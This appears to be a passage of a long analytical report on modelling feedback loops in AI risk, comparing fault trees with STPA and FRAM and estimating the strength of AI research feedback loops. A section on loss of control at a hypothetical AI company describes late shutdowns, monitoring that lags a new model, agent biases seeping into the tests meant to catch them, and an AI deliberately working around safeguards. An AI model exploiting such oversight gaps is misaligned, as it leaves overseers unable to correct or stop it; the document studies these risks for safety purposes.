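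Researchers have turned the INUS idea into software that accepts loops. CRAN's *Causal Modeling with Coincidence Analysis* (2025) describes Coincidence Analysis as a method for recovering INUS causation from data. Its manual page on loops, R Documentation's *Detect cyclic substructures in complex solution formulas (csf)*, defines a cycle as a chain of factors in which each is an INUS condition of the next and the last is the same as the first. By default, the program reports models with such cycles if they fit the data.

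The manual also warns that loops make the results "massively ambiguous". The factors in a loop depend on one another so heavily that even good observational data contain too few different combinations of them to show what causes what. For one sample dataset, with an imperfect fit allowed, the program finds 47 models, some with loops and some without. A user with reasons from outside the data to rule out loops can set the program to discard the cyclic models.

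One option in the program comes close to separating reinforcing loops from balancing ones. Suppose a heater being on contributes to a room being warm, and the room *not* being warm contributes to the heater being on. The default setting counts this balancing loop as a cycle because the same two factors appear in both formulas. The stricter setting does not, because a warm room never leads back to the heater being on. Neither setting quantifies a loop's strength.

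### One diagram, three outcomes

The gain matters most in the loop from AI capability to revenue and back. Suppose a company receives a one-time extra billion dollars, and each turn of the loop brings in g times as much as the turn before. If the gain g is below 1, the total again comes to 1/(1 − g) billion dollars.

| Loop gain | Total after 10 turns | Total after 50 turns | Total in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
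| 0.8 | $4.6 billion | $5.0 billion | $5 billion |
| 0.95 | $8.6 billion | $18.5 billion | $20 billion |
| 1.05 | $14.2 billion | $220.8 billion | no limit |

In every row, extra money arrives, the company spends it on computers, the computers make the models better, and customers pay more. A fault tree that records only whether each of these events happens has the same minimal cut sets at 0.8 as at 1.05. Unrolling the tree only repeats the same events fifty times with different dates.

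An analyst can choose a threshold and make the top event "the extra revenue passes $100 billion by turn 50". At a gain of 1.05 the revenue passes that threshold on turn 36, and at 0.95 it never does. The event is clear enough to put in a tree, but someone has to add up the series first and enter the result, because a fault tree can't do that calculation.

The calculation also assumes that the gain stays the same for fifty turns, which would not happen in a real market. A changing gain makes the yes-or-no version less informative. If the gain starts at 1.05 and falls to 0.95 after ten turns because customers have bought all they want, the loop switches from growth to decline, but the yes-or-no version doesn't change because every link still exists.

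Mackie saw that some causal claims concern how one amount depends on others, not just whether something is present or absent. A full account of such a claim identifies all the factors on which the amount depends and the law by which it depends on them. Mackie regards presence and absence as a limiting case of this more general relationship. In these terms, a fault tree for the revenue loop can list the factors but leaves out the law, which includes the gain.

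### Two links of uncertain strength

Perhaps the analyst doesn't know the gain and wants a probability, which is what fault trees are for. Divide the loop into two links, one from capability to revenue and the other from revenue back to capability. Suppose that each link multiplies a change by either 0.8 or 1.4, with equal chances, and that the two are independent. The loop gain is the product:

| | Revenue to capability: 0.8 | Revenue to capability: 1.4 |
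|---|---|---|
| **Capability to revenue: 0.8** | 0.64 | 1.12 |
| **Capability to revenue: 1.4** | 1.12 | 1.96 |

The gain exceeds 1 in three of the four equally likely cases, so the loop runs away with a probability of 75%. An AND gate that requires both links to exceed 1 gives 25%. It misses the two cases in which one strong link makes up for a weak one. An AND gate that requires only that both links exist gives 100%.

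The right gate depends on the values of the links. With these numbers, an OR gate that is triggered when at least one link exceeds 1 gives exactly 75%, so a defender of fault trees could reply that this analyst chose the wrong gate. But if the higher value is 1.2 instead of 1.4, the mixed cases have a gain of 0.96, and the AND gate is right. The analyst therefore has to multiply the links before choosing the gate, and that multiplication already gives the answer.

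A finer tree can approximate the multiplication. If each link has ten possible strengths, each a fixed percentage above the one below, the minimal cut sets are the combinations that just push the gain past 1, such as "the first link is at level 3 or higher and the second at level 6 or higher". If a gain of 1 lies in the middle of the range, two links need 10 minimal cut sets and four links need 670. This is logically sound but laborious, and a reader would learn more from the strengths of the four links.

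### What unrolling costs

The tree for the model's rights grows slowly. With a copy for each day of the year, there are 730 minimal cut sets, two per day, for the event that the model has its rights on the last day. Most differ only by date, and software can group them.

Probabilities take more work to obtain than cut sets. Suppose a dynamic Bayesian network has three variables, capability, revenue and computing power, each of which can be low, medium or high. Each variable depends on its own level a month earlier and on the level, also a month earlier, of the variable before it in the loop. Over ten years, the network has 360 nodes. For each variable, the two earlier levels can combine in nine ways, and each combination needs two probabilities (the third follows because they add up to 1). The network therefore needs 54 numbers for each of the 119 steps from one month to the next, plus 6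 for the first month, or 6,432 in all.

No panel of experts could supply 6,432 numbers, so analysts normally assume that the same rules apply at every step, which reduces the count to 60. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026), a study of how well nuclear plant operators understand what is happening around them, gives the reason for this assumption. Analysts treat the network's structure and dependencies as fixed because modelling the complete evolution of all the variables is computationally intractable.

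This assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. In the earlier example of a market that fills up, the gain fell as the company grew, but the formula was the same every year. A network can represent that if company size is one of its variables, but not if the change comes from something it leaves out. For example, if attackers invent a new kind of attack, or AI takes over a research task that only people could do before, last month's table is wrong for this month.

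The choice of time step also causes trouble. *Gene regulatory network inference* points out that a dynamic Bayesian network forces all processes to have essentially the same time-scale, but the time-scales in AI threat scenarios are far apart. Attackers sometimes answer a new defence within hours, while a data centre takes years to build. A network with hourly steps would need 87,600 copies of every variable to cover ten years. With yearly steps, attack and defence would respond to each other many times within a single step, so the analyst would have to put both arrows into the same year, which would bring back the circle that unrolling removed.

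Kraus allows for that possibility in the work on materials. If no loop remains within a time step, the computer can calculate the step in a single pass, but a solution may exist even if a loop does remain. The computer can often solve the loop's equations together, usually by repeated approximation. The analyst then has to check again whether there is exactly one solution and whether the process would reach it.

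*Gene regulatory network inference* suggests another remedy, which is to treat time as continuous, using either differential equations or a special kind of Bayesian network. For a loop of quantities, this leads to the method growth modellers use. Their simulations are also unrolled loops, but they carry amounts from week to week, where a fault tree would carry yes or no. A fault tree can still use the simulations' output, such as the probability that capability passes some threshold within five years.

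### Testing a threat model that contains a loop

A fault tree correctly captures one property of loops, which is that breaking any link breaks the whole loop. A loop's gain is the product of its links' gains, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Someone who shows that extra revenue doesn't lead to more computing power has refuted that loop, however strong the other links are. A company or government that wants to stop the loop can cut whichever link is easiest.

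The analyst needs to distinguish a loop's links from the trigger that starts it. The engineer's mistaken grant was only a trigger, so withdrawing it left the loop running. Repairing the flaw that restores the rights would cut a link. Even then, any stock the loop has built up may remain. For example, a company whose revenue stops paying for new computers still owns the ones it has bought.

Showing that every link exists is a much weaker result than showing that one is missing, because it establishes only that the gain isn't zero. To tell whether a loop fades or runs away, a test has to measure how much of a change comes back. It also has to measure how long the change takes to come back.

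Measuring the gain accurately enough can be difficult. Suppose a loop has four links and a researcher measures each with an error of about 5%. If the errors are independent, the error in the product is about 10%. An estimate of 0.5 is reassuring, because the true gain is unlikely to be much above 0.6. But if the estimate is 1.0, the true gain could be 0.95, in which case an extra billion dollars eventually becomes 20 billion, or 1.05, in which case it grows without limit. Researchers may do better to follow one change all the way round the loop than to measure every link separately.

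Observing quantities as they grow together isn't enough to identify what causes what. Kraus shows this with a simulated plate whose material responds to temperature and moisture. When the two varied almost perfectly in step, with a correlation of −0.998, the method never recovered the true causes. Its models still had an error of 3.6% within their training range, but in a hot and humid climate absent from the training data, their error averaged 16.9% and reached 41.5%. When the simulated tests set temperature and moisture independently, the method recovered the exact diagram in 7 of 10 runs at a low level of measurement noise, and its models' error stayed within 3.2% in the new climate.

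OpenAI's revenue and computing capacity have also risen together. A model fitted to those figures could predict next year well and still be wrong about what would happen if a government limited computing power but not revenue. To find out, someone has to change one quantity separately, or find a case where an outside event changed it, such as a delay to a data centre.

Kraus's method also shows why a loop can seem unimportant when fitting a model to data. Damage changes the strain throughout the plate, and strain causes more damage. During fitting, the method takes the measured strain as given, which breaks this loop. Predicting how the plate would behave in a new climate requires solving the whole loop, because there are no measurements yet. Similarly, the cyberattack models could take AI capability as an input while somebody measured it, but a forecast of how a new policy would affect capability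 has to include the loop.

Finding that one loop is too weak to sustain growth also doesn't rule out growth from several loops together. Suppose the loop through revenue returns 0.6 of a change after one year, and a second loop, in which AI helps to improve AI, returns 0.5 after three years. Each would fade by itself, but together they return 1.1, and the quantity they share eventually grows by about 5% a year. A researcher who tested each loop separately would miss this growth. If the second loop also took only one year, growth would be 10% a year, so its delay affects the speed of growth but not whether it continues.

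When there are several loops, the natural question for a fault tree is which links to cut to break them all. Baier and colleagues use a similar idea, a set of variables that together break every cycle in a network. Here capability is on both loops, so limiting it would stop both, while limiting spending would stop only the loop through revenue. Finding such sets requires only the diagram, not estimates of gain.

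But a cut can also remove a balancing loop. If a company stops selling its newest model and uses it only for its own research, it cuts the link from that model's capability to revenue. It also loses reports from outside users who would have noticed the model's faults, and those reports might have been slowing the research loop. If the research loop has a gain of 1.05 and the response to the reports subtracts 0.25, a change that used to fade now grows. The diagram shows that the cut affects both loops, but we need the numbers to see that it makes matters worse.

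## Do systems methods find dangers that fault trees miss?

An analyst can unroll a feedback loop into a fault tree only after noticing the loop, so a tree can omit a danger that would have been easy to represent. Supporters of STPA and FRAM claim that people notice more dangers when they start from how a system is controlled (STPA) or how its performance ordinarily varies (FRAM). Researchers can test this by giving the same system to analysts who use different methods and comparing the dangers they find.

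### Comparisons by STPA's developers

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes several early comparisons. In one, Ishimatsu and colleagues applied STPA to the H-II Transfer Vehicle, an unmanned Japanese spacecraft that supplied the International Space Station. Engineers had already used fault trees to certify it. Ishimatsu and colleagues reported finding every cause in the fault trees, plus others in the software, the design and the way the parts fitted together. In another comparison, Fleming and colleagues studied a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, and found 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official analyses.

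Sulaman and colleagues point out that people who created or helped develop STPA ran the earlier comparisons. The findings of those comparisons may still be right, since anyone can check whether 19 requirements are missing from a document. But it is hard to credit the method for them, because in both cases the STPA analysts looked at a system that others had already analysed. A new team that drew a second fault tree might also have found things the original team missed.

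The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, used a better study design. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a presentation on STPA, lists EPRI's work as a blind study of which methods could identify an accident. The system was high-pressure coolant injection, which pumps water into a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Testing methods against a known accident avoids arguments about what counts as a hazard.

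EPRI's project manager, Ray Torok, told advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that EPRI took up the work because electricity companies had found traditional failure analysis less effective than they would like on digital controls (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, 2013). Torok also distinguished fault trees, which work down from an outcome, from failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which works up from the parts. In FMEA, analysts consider how each small part could fail and trace the consequences, many of which have no bearing on safety. Torok guessed that starting from the top might cut a thousand-page FMEA to a hundred pages. STPA also starts from the top, so if it does better than FMEA in other comparisons, the reason may be something it shares with fault trees.

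EPRI's study wasn't independent of STPA's developers, because John Thomas, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, was on the team that presented it. A single accident also gives only one result per method, which could depend on a good analyst or a lucky guess. In 2014 VTT, a Finnish research institute, reviewed fault trees, FMEA and STPA for nuclear control systems. It was positive about STPA but wanted more independent experience with it.

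### Twenty-one students and three methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. They divided the students at random into three teams of seven. The teams analysed software for a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. Each team used each method once, on a different system each time, so a strong team or an easy system couldn't favour one method throughout. The students, who didn't know the hypotheses, had two hours of training in each method and two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

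| Average per team | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken, in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant, but they rest on only nine results, three for each method. Part of STPA's lead came from the extra time spent on it. Measured per minute, its lead over fault trees falls from 92% to about 45%, and its lead over FMEA from 36% to about 10%.

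Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the top row "recall", which suggests the proportion of the real requirements that each method found. But the three averages, 0.231, 0.326 and 0.443, add up to 1. This would happen if no two methods produced the same requirement, which is hard to believe when three teams study the same train doors. It would also happen if shared requirements were counted once for each method. In that case, 44% is only STPA's share of a combined list and doesn't show how many of the STPA teams' requirements the fault tree teams missed. The study also had no answer key to separate important requirements from trivial ones.

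The row for types has a different problem. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took their list of types partly from a NASA guidebook and partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, so they scored all three methods partly on the categories that STPA directs people to look for. The list included missing feedback, so this comparison came closest to testing what matters for loops, but the published results give only the total number of types found with each method, not which ones the fault tree teams missed.

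The experiment is independent of Leveson's group but not of STPA, because one of the three people in the pilot study was developing software for it. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that students may not represent professionals and planned to repeat the comparison with experts. A method that supplies prompts may help beginners more than experienced engineers, who might not need prompts to draw a fault tree.

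### One car and two analysts

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't react. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA, and another then used FMEA without looking at the earlier results. Neither had a time limit, and the two analyses took about equally long. None of the four researchers had helped to develop STPA.

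The STPA analyst found 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst 21. Some of these were the same hazard in different words, so the combined list has 30. Both analysts found 11 of them, the STPA analyst alone found another 11, and the FMEA analyst alone found 8. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods "deliver similar analysis results".

The STPA analyst did not do noticeably better on software, which is supposed to be one of the method's strengths. Two of the hazards that only this analyst found involved interactions between components, compared with none for FMEA. STPA did produce more detailed causes. Its prompts led the analyst to ask what would happen if each signal were missing, wrong or late, and "delayed communication" appears repeatedly in the results.

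A late signal is a feedback problem, because the car has to detect an obstacle in time to correct its speed. But the FMEA analyst found feedback problems too, and was the only one to notice that an attacker might impersonate one of the car's sensors and give the controller a false picture of the road. These are all ways a balancing loop can fail. None of the 22 STPA hazards describes a reinforcing loop, so we can't tell from this study whether STPA helps people notice those.

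Each analyst missed many of the hazards the other found, which suggests that both missed some others. We can estimate the total from the overlap between their lists, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches. The FMEA analyst found 11 of the STPA analyst's 22 hazards, or half. If this analyst also found half of all the hazards in the system, the 19 on the FMEA list imply about 38 in total, eight more than the two analysts found together. The estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. If some are obvious to everyone, the true number is probably higher.

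Because only one person used each method, we can't tell whether the method or the person caused the difference. Two engineers who both used STPA might also have agreed on only half of their hazards. Separating the two effects would require at least two analysts for each method, working independently.

Neither of these studies by outsiders is a strong test of fault trees. Sulaman and colleagues didn't use them, and the Stuttgart students had only just learned how. Companies may have better evidence that they don't publish. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (2025), a set of slides hosted by MIT's STPA group, quotes experts from an evaluation for aviation regulators. One argued that without clear rules on new methods, companies have little or no incentive to share the safety concerns those methods reveal. Companies have even less reason to report that an expensive new analysis found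 no additional dangers.

### Three systems methods at an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three methods to an imaginary AI company that uses an AI agent to write its own code. They based the company on AI companies' published safety policies and reports, on laws, and on research into controlling AI, and assumed that it has a reasonable set of safeguards. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the AI's changes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm.

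They set fault trees aside before they started, for two reasons. They argue that a fault tree traces a disaster to the failure of individual parts, so it misses dangers that come from the way working parts interact. They also argue that a fault tree assumes an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. Neither reason concerns feedback loops, and both are more accurate about how people tend to use fault trees than about what fault trees can express. An AND gate can join two conditions that aren't failures, as at the English chemical plant, and the tree for voters losing control over AI in government needed no triggering event.

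Carlucci and colleagues have better reasons for avoiding numbers. Loss of control has no standard catalogue of steps like the one available for cyberattacks. There are also no past catastrophes to count, and tests of what a model is inclined to do are still immature. These gaps make probabilities hard to assign, but analysts could still draw a tree and list its minimal cut sets.

The first of their methods, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), looks for gaps in a description of how an organisation is meant to work. Carlucci and colleagues wrote the description themselves from public sources and found about 50 gaps. The sources don't identify who is responsible for four control actions, one of which is pausing or restricting a model already in use when confidence in it falls. They do name an official who can approve temporary use inside the company before a full audit is complete,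 but no one who would be required to restrict that use later. A table in the paper gives the same official a general power to restrict deployment, so the gap is smaller than the main text suggests. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have filled these roles without announcing it.

A gap like this is a balancing loop that is missing its controller. Someone who examines how each part of an organisation could fail might overlook the gap because there is no part to examine.

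### Feedback that arrives too late

For the STPA analysis, Carlucci and colleagues drew a control structure in which a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the AI agent all act, directly or indirectly, on the company's code. They listed 22 unsafe control actions and discuss one at length, in which the oversight team shuts the agent down too late, after it has produced something harmful.

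Carlucci and colleagues trace a team's failure to respond to a danger in time to two main causes. The team may recognise the danger but need approvals that take too long, or the warning may be delayed or lost before it reaches the team. Both can happen even when everyone follows the rules. They present finding such problems as a strength of STPA compared with other methods, because the fault is in the design and no component has to break.

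The finding is plausible, and it does concern feedback. But in STPA, the analyst asks whether each control action could come too late, so an analysis of any company would probably produce a similar finding. Mylius had already found a late shutdown by applying STPA to a similar scenario. Because the same question led to both results, their agreement is weak evidence that late shutdowns are an especially serious danger for AI companies.

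The same caution applies to the longer list of causes. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate roughly 250 scenarios, checked them, and had another copy of the model sort them into 35 general types. Nine of these types involve missing, late, misleading or otherwise poor feedback. That count may partly reflect how the search was set up, because one of the four questions that guided it was specifically about scenarios with bad feedback.

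They also state that the oversight process must detect a problem and intervene faster than the agent can do anything that affects safety, a requirement that a late shutdown violates. They don't estimate either speed, and a fault tree that included the late shutdown would need both estimates to give a probability.

### AI-written code as the standard for AI-written code

Carlucci and colleagues found a reinforcing loop with FRAM. They divided the company's work into six activities and traced how the output of each affects the others. One path returns to its starting point:

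```
agent writes code and explains it
  -> developer submits the code
  -> company adds it to the shared codebase
  -> agent reads the codebase before its next task
```

Each pass through this loop adds more of the agent's work to the material that people and programs use to judge what normal code looks like. Over months, the tests, documentation and reviewers' expectations increasingly reflect the agent's judgement. If the agent has a consistent bias, the bias gets into the tests that are supposed to catch it, even if nothing breaks and nobody behaves badly.

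This is the clearest case in these studies of a systems method leading analysts to a reinforcing loop. FRAM helped because it requires analysts to ask where each output goes next. Analysts drawing a fault tree work backwards from an outcome and tend to stop when they reach something familiar, such as "tests miss the flaw".

How dangerous this is depends on the loop's strength. Suppose that an agent working from clean code puts a certain flaw into 2% of what it writes, and that it also picks up the flaw from existing code. If a share x of the codebase has the flaw, let new code have it at a rate of 0.02 + k·x, where k measures how strongly the agent copies what it reads. Once the agent has rewritten everything and nobody has corrected it, the share settles where

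```
x = 0.02 + k·x,   so   x = 0.02 / (1 − k)
```

In this invented example, the flaw ends up in 4% of the code when k is 0.5 and 20% when k is 0.9. A fault tree that used the original 2% would underestimate the flaw's prevalence by a factor of two in the first case and ten in the second. A company could estimate k by giving an agent the same tasks in several copies of a codebase with different amounts of flawed code.

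The other three patterns that Carlucci and colleagues found with FRAM don't need a loop:

- *Safeguards drift together.* One set of policies governs the developer, the agent, the code review and the monitoring. Under pressure to work faster, people relax the policies a little at a time, which weakens all the safeguards at once.
- *A new model arrives.* The agent's behaviour changes overnight, while the monitoring still fits the old model.
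- *Reviewers read the agent's explanation.* A reviewer who has just read what the code is meant to do may confirm that account instead of judging the code independently.

Policies that weaken several safeguards are a shared cause, like the logging system in the weights tree, and a fault tree can include them once somebody has thought of them. A Bayesian network can represent the reviewer's reliance on the explanation. Systems methods may well have helped the analysts see these dangers, but fault trees' inability to contain feedback loops wasn't the reason.

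### What the AI study could not test

Carlucci and colleagues compare their findings with tests of AI models, such as capability tests, and argue convincingly that such tests would not reveal a slow approval process or a missing official. They did not draw a fault tree of the same company, so their study can't show that fault tree analysts would have missed anything.

Carlucci and colleagues also worked entirely from public documents. FRAM is meant for studying how people actually work, which can differ greatly from what a company publishes, and they say they haven't confirmed that any of the dangers occur in practice. They dropped two of their early patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions. An AI that deliberately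 worked around its safeguards would break that assumption.

Carlucci and colleagues chose not to estimate probabilities or rank the dangers, because estimates from public information would look better founded than they are. They expect someone inside a company to do the ranking, using records of past incidents and reviewers' workloads. They also suggest measurements that companies could report regularly, including the time from an alert to an intervention and the amount of AI-written code compared with reviewers' capacity. The first is a delay in a balancing loop, so these figures would help modellers as much as regulators.

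Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and list different hazards, which they consider normal for such methods. They also used language models to suggest scenarios and patterns, which may have influenced what they considered. They offer their results as a list of candidates. Fault trees vary in the same way, since two engineers can choose different top events and stop at different causes, but nobody measured this variation for either method here.

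### A trial with a known answer

EPRI's idea of testing methods against a real accident could settle much of this question if researchers repeated the test on a larger scale. They would collect design documents for several systems that later had accidents, using only documents written before the accidents, and give them to teams who had never heard of those accidents. Some teams would use fault trees, some STPA and some FRAM, and all would have equal time and experienced leaders. Judges who didn't know which method each team used would then compare the team's scenarios with the accident investigation.

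The trial would need to limit how many scenarios each team can submit, perhaps to the ten it considers most important, because a team that can submit 250 will probably include the accident somewhere. The trial should also include some systems that ran for decades without an accident, to show how often teams using each method warn of accidents that never happened.

To find out whether loops explain any advantage, researchers should choose some accidents that involved a reinforcing loop, some in which a correction failed or came late, and some with no important feedback. If STPA teams did better by the same amount on all three kinds, the benefit would come from something else, such as better prompts. If they did better only where a correction failed or came late, STPA would be good for checking safeguards but not necessarily for finding runaway growth.

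Such a trial would need many analyses. Suppose fault tree teams find the accident 30% of the time and STPA teams 60%. Researchers would need about 42 analyses with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Seven teams per method could produce these by working on six accidents each. Finding out whether the advantage is larger for accidents with loops would take several times as many analyses. The Stuttgart experiment had only three per method.

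AI companies have had few well-documented accidents to test the methods on, and if a team uses a language model, the model's training data may include reports of the accident. Researchers could instead invent a company and plant flaws in its procedures, including a reinforcing loop whose gain they know. People tend to plant the kinds of flaw that their favourite method finds, so supporters of fault trees and supporters of STPA should each plant half the flaws.

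## How strong are the loops in AI development?

Leaving out a weak loop causes only a small error by the standards of AI threat models. With a gain of 0.1, for example, feedback makes the effect of a change only about 11% larger. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on three reinforcing loops: AI speeds up AI research, revenue pays for computing power, and competition reduces caution. Nobody has measured the gain of any of these loops directly, but there is enough data to estimate it roughly for the AI research loop.

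### What extra research effort buys

In the growth equation for AI research, progress speeds up after full automation if the number r is above 1. If r is 1.2, for example, doubling research effort eventually makes software 2.3 times as efficient.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, which Ho and Whitfill derived from historical data on three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half of full automation.

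Earlier work was less certain. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho reviewed the available estimates in 2024. According to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the review found that r may be high enough for an explosion, but the evidence was imperfect and varied from one field to another.

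Cunningham and colleagues get an r of about 1 by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research staff and computing power for experiments. All three have roughly tripled each year. The result is sensitive to the figure for software efficiency. They also list an estimate of 2.5-fold growth a year for the main stage of training alone, which would make r about 0.8, and one of tenfold growth for the whole process, which would make it 2.1.

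All these values of r apply to a company where AI does all the research. Today people still do much of the research, so the current gain also depends on how much AI helps them.

### A rough gain for today

Cunningham and colleagues have come closest to estimating today's gain. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The next step is to estimate how much each extra point speeds up research.

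For that they use a survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was close to zero. Staff at Anthropic later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Sixteen steps of about 9% each multiply to four, so

```
gain = r × extra productivity per point × points per unit of efficiency growth
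     = 1 × 0.087 × 6.5
     = 0.56
```

The 0.087 is the 9% expressed as a continuous growth rate, and the 6.5 is the 4.5 points per doubling converted to the same scale. For the gain to reach 1, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

A gain of 0.56 is too low for progress to accelerate without outside help, but it still has a large effect. If people and money keep adding to research effort at a steady rate, software improves about 2.3 times as fast in the long run as it would without the loop (1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3). A model of AI capability that left out the loop would underestimate that growth by more than half.

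The estimate is also fragile. The table shows the gain for different values of r and of the speed-up from AI:

| | AI doubles research productivity | AI quadruples it |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| r = 1.2 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| r = 1.9 | 0.54 | 1.07 |
| r = 2.1 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People tend to report how much faster they do their own tasks, and labour is only part of what research needs. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But averaging over 16 points hides any recent rise. The latest point may have helped much more than the first, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

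METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the effect of capability on the rate of software progress the most uncertain relationship in the model and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

### Why faster tasks are not a measured gain

AI companies publish many figures about their own use of AI. By mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research staff were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, estimated how often agents complete a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

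| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also depends on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These are large improvements in seven months, but doubling the success rate doesn't double the speed of research. Suppose that tasks of two to four hours take up half of a researcher's time, and that the ones agents can do no longer take any of it. At a success rate of 23%, the researcher works 1.13 times as fast as without agents. At 46%, the researcher works 1.30 times as fast, which is 15% faster than at 23%. The work that agents can't do then takes up a larger share of the day, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

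The company also warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of activity. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than ever before, but they also had much more computing power. Planning what this work should achieve remained a tiny fraction of the agents' output.

Spending on agents is an even weaker measure, because it measures the inputs to research rather than the results. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users now use up to $23,000 a day.

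Calculating a gain from any of these figures would require showing how much more efficient the next model became because agents did the work. Even if agents succeeded at all of today's tasks, that effect would still be uncertain if they had to wait for a free computer to get results.

### Whether experiments run short of computing power

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If a company gains many more AI researchers without adding computers, the researchers may have to wait to run experiments. Or they may need fewer experiments because they think harder about each one.

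Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power from the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per employee, one can replace the other fairly easily. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for a lack of computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress.

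Whitfill and Wu's basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that computing power is no obstacle. But the AI models that companies train have grown enormously, and an experiment may have to be nearly as large as the final model to be informative. When Whitfill and Wu count experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, each experiment has become more expensive relative to staff, and the elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

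So the same 27 data points support opposite conclusions. The data are also poor, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The exact fraction doesn't affect the result, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over the years.

The central disagreement is whether small experiments predict results in large models. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might help them find better ways to do so. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* covers only how far AI can replace human labour, so it doesn't resolve this disagreement.

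### Choosing better experiments

A researcher with good judgement gets more from the same computers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent always runs the experiments on a single graphics chip. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on the chip. The standard for each problem is the best attempt by any of 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits.

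The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

The quality of the final result tells a calmer story. It has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching a good result, and their best results have improved more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI to look for ideas that were new to the literature. It found none in 540 final submissions or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. (The human experts' final submissions contained none either, so this may reveal as much about 40-hour problems as about AI.)

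The problems were unusually tidy because each came with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The test also gives models the problem to work on, but choosing a good problem is a large part of research.

Jaffe and Sherburn then put their trend into two existing models, stressing that these were naive extrapolations. In some simulations of the AI Futures Project's model, better judgement alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. Adding the trend raised the share of such simulations from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

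In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better judgement makes the loop self-sustaining for most plausible settings, but only if AI directs every experiment and companies spend nothing on human researchers. If people still receive a third of research spending, the loop sustains itself only under favourable settings, and it fails altogether once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments. With that split, the loop would not sustain itself.

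### Following the money

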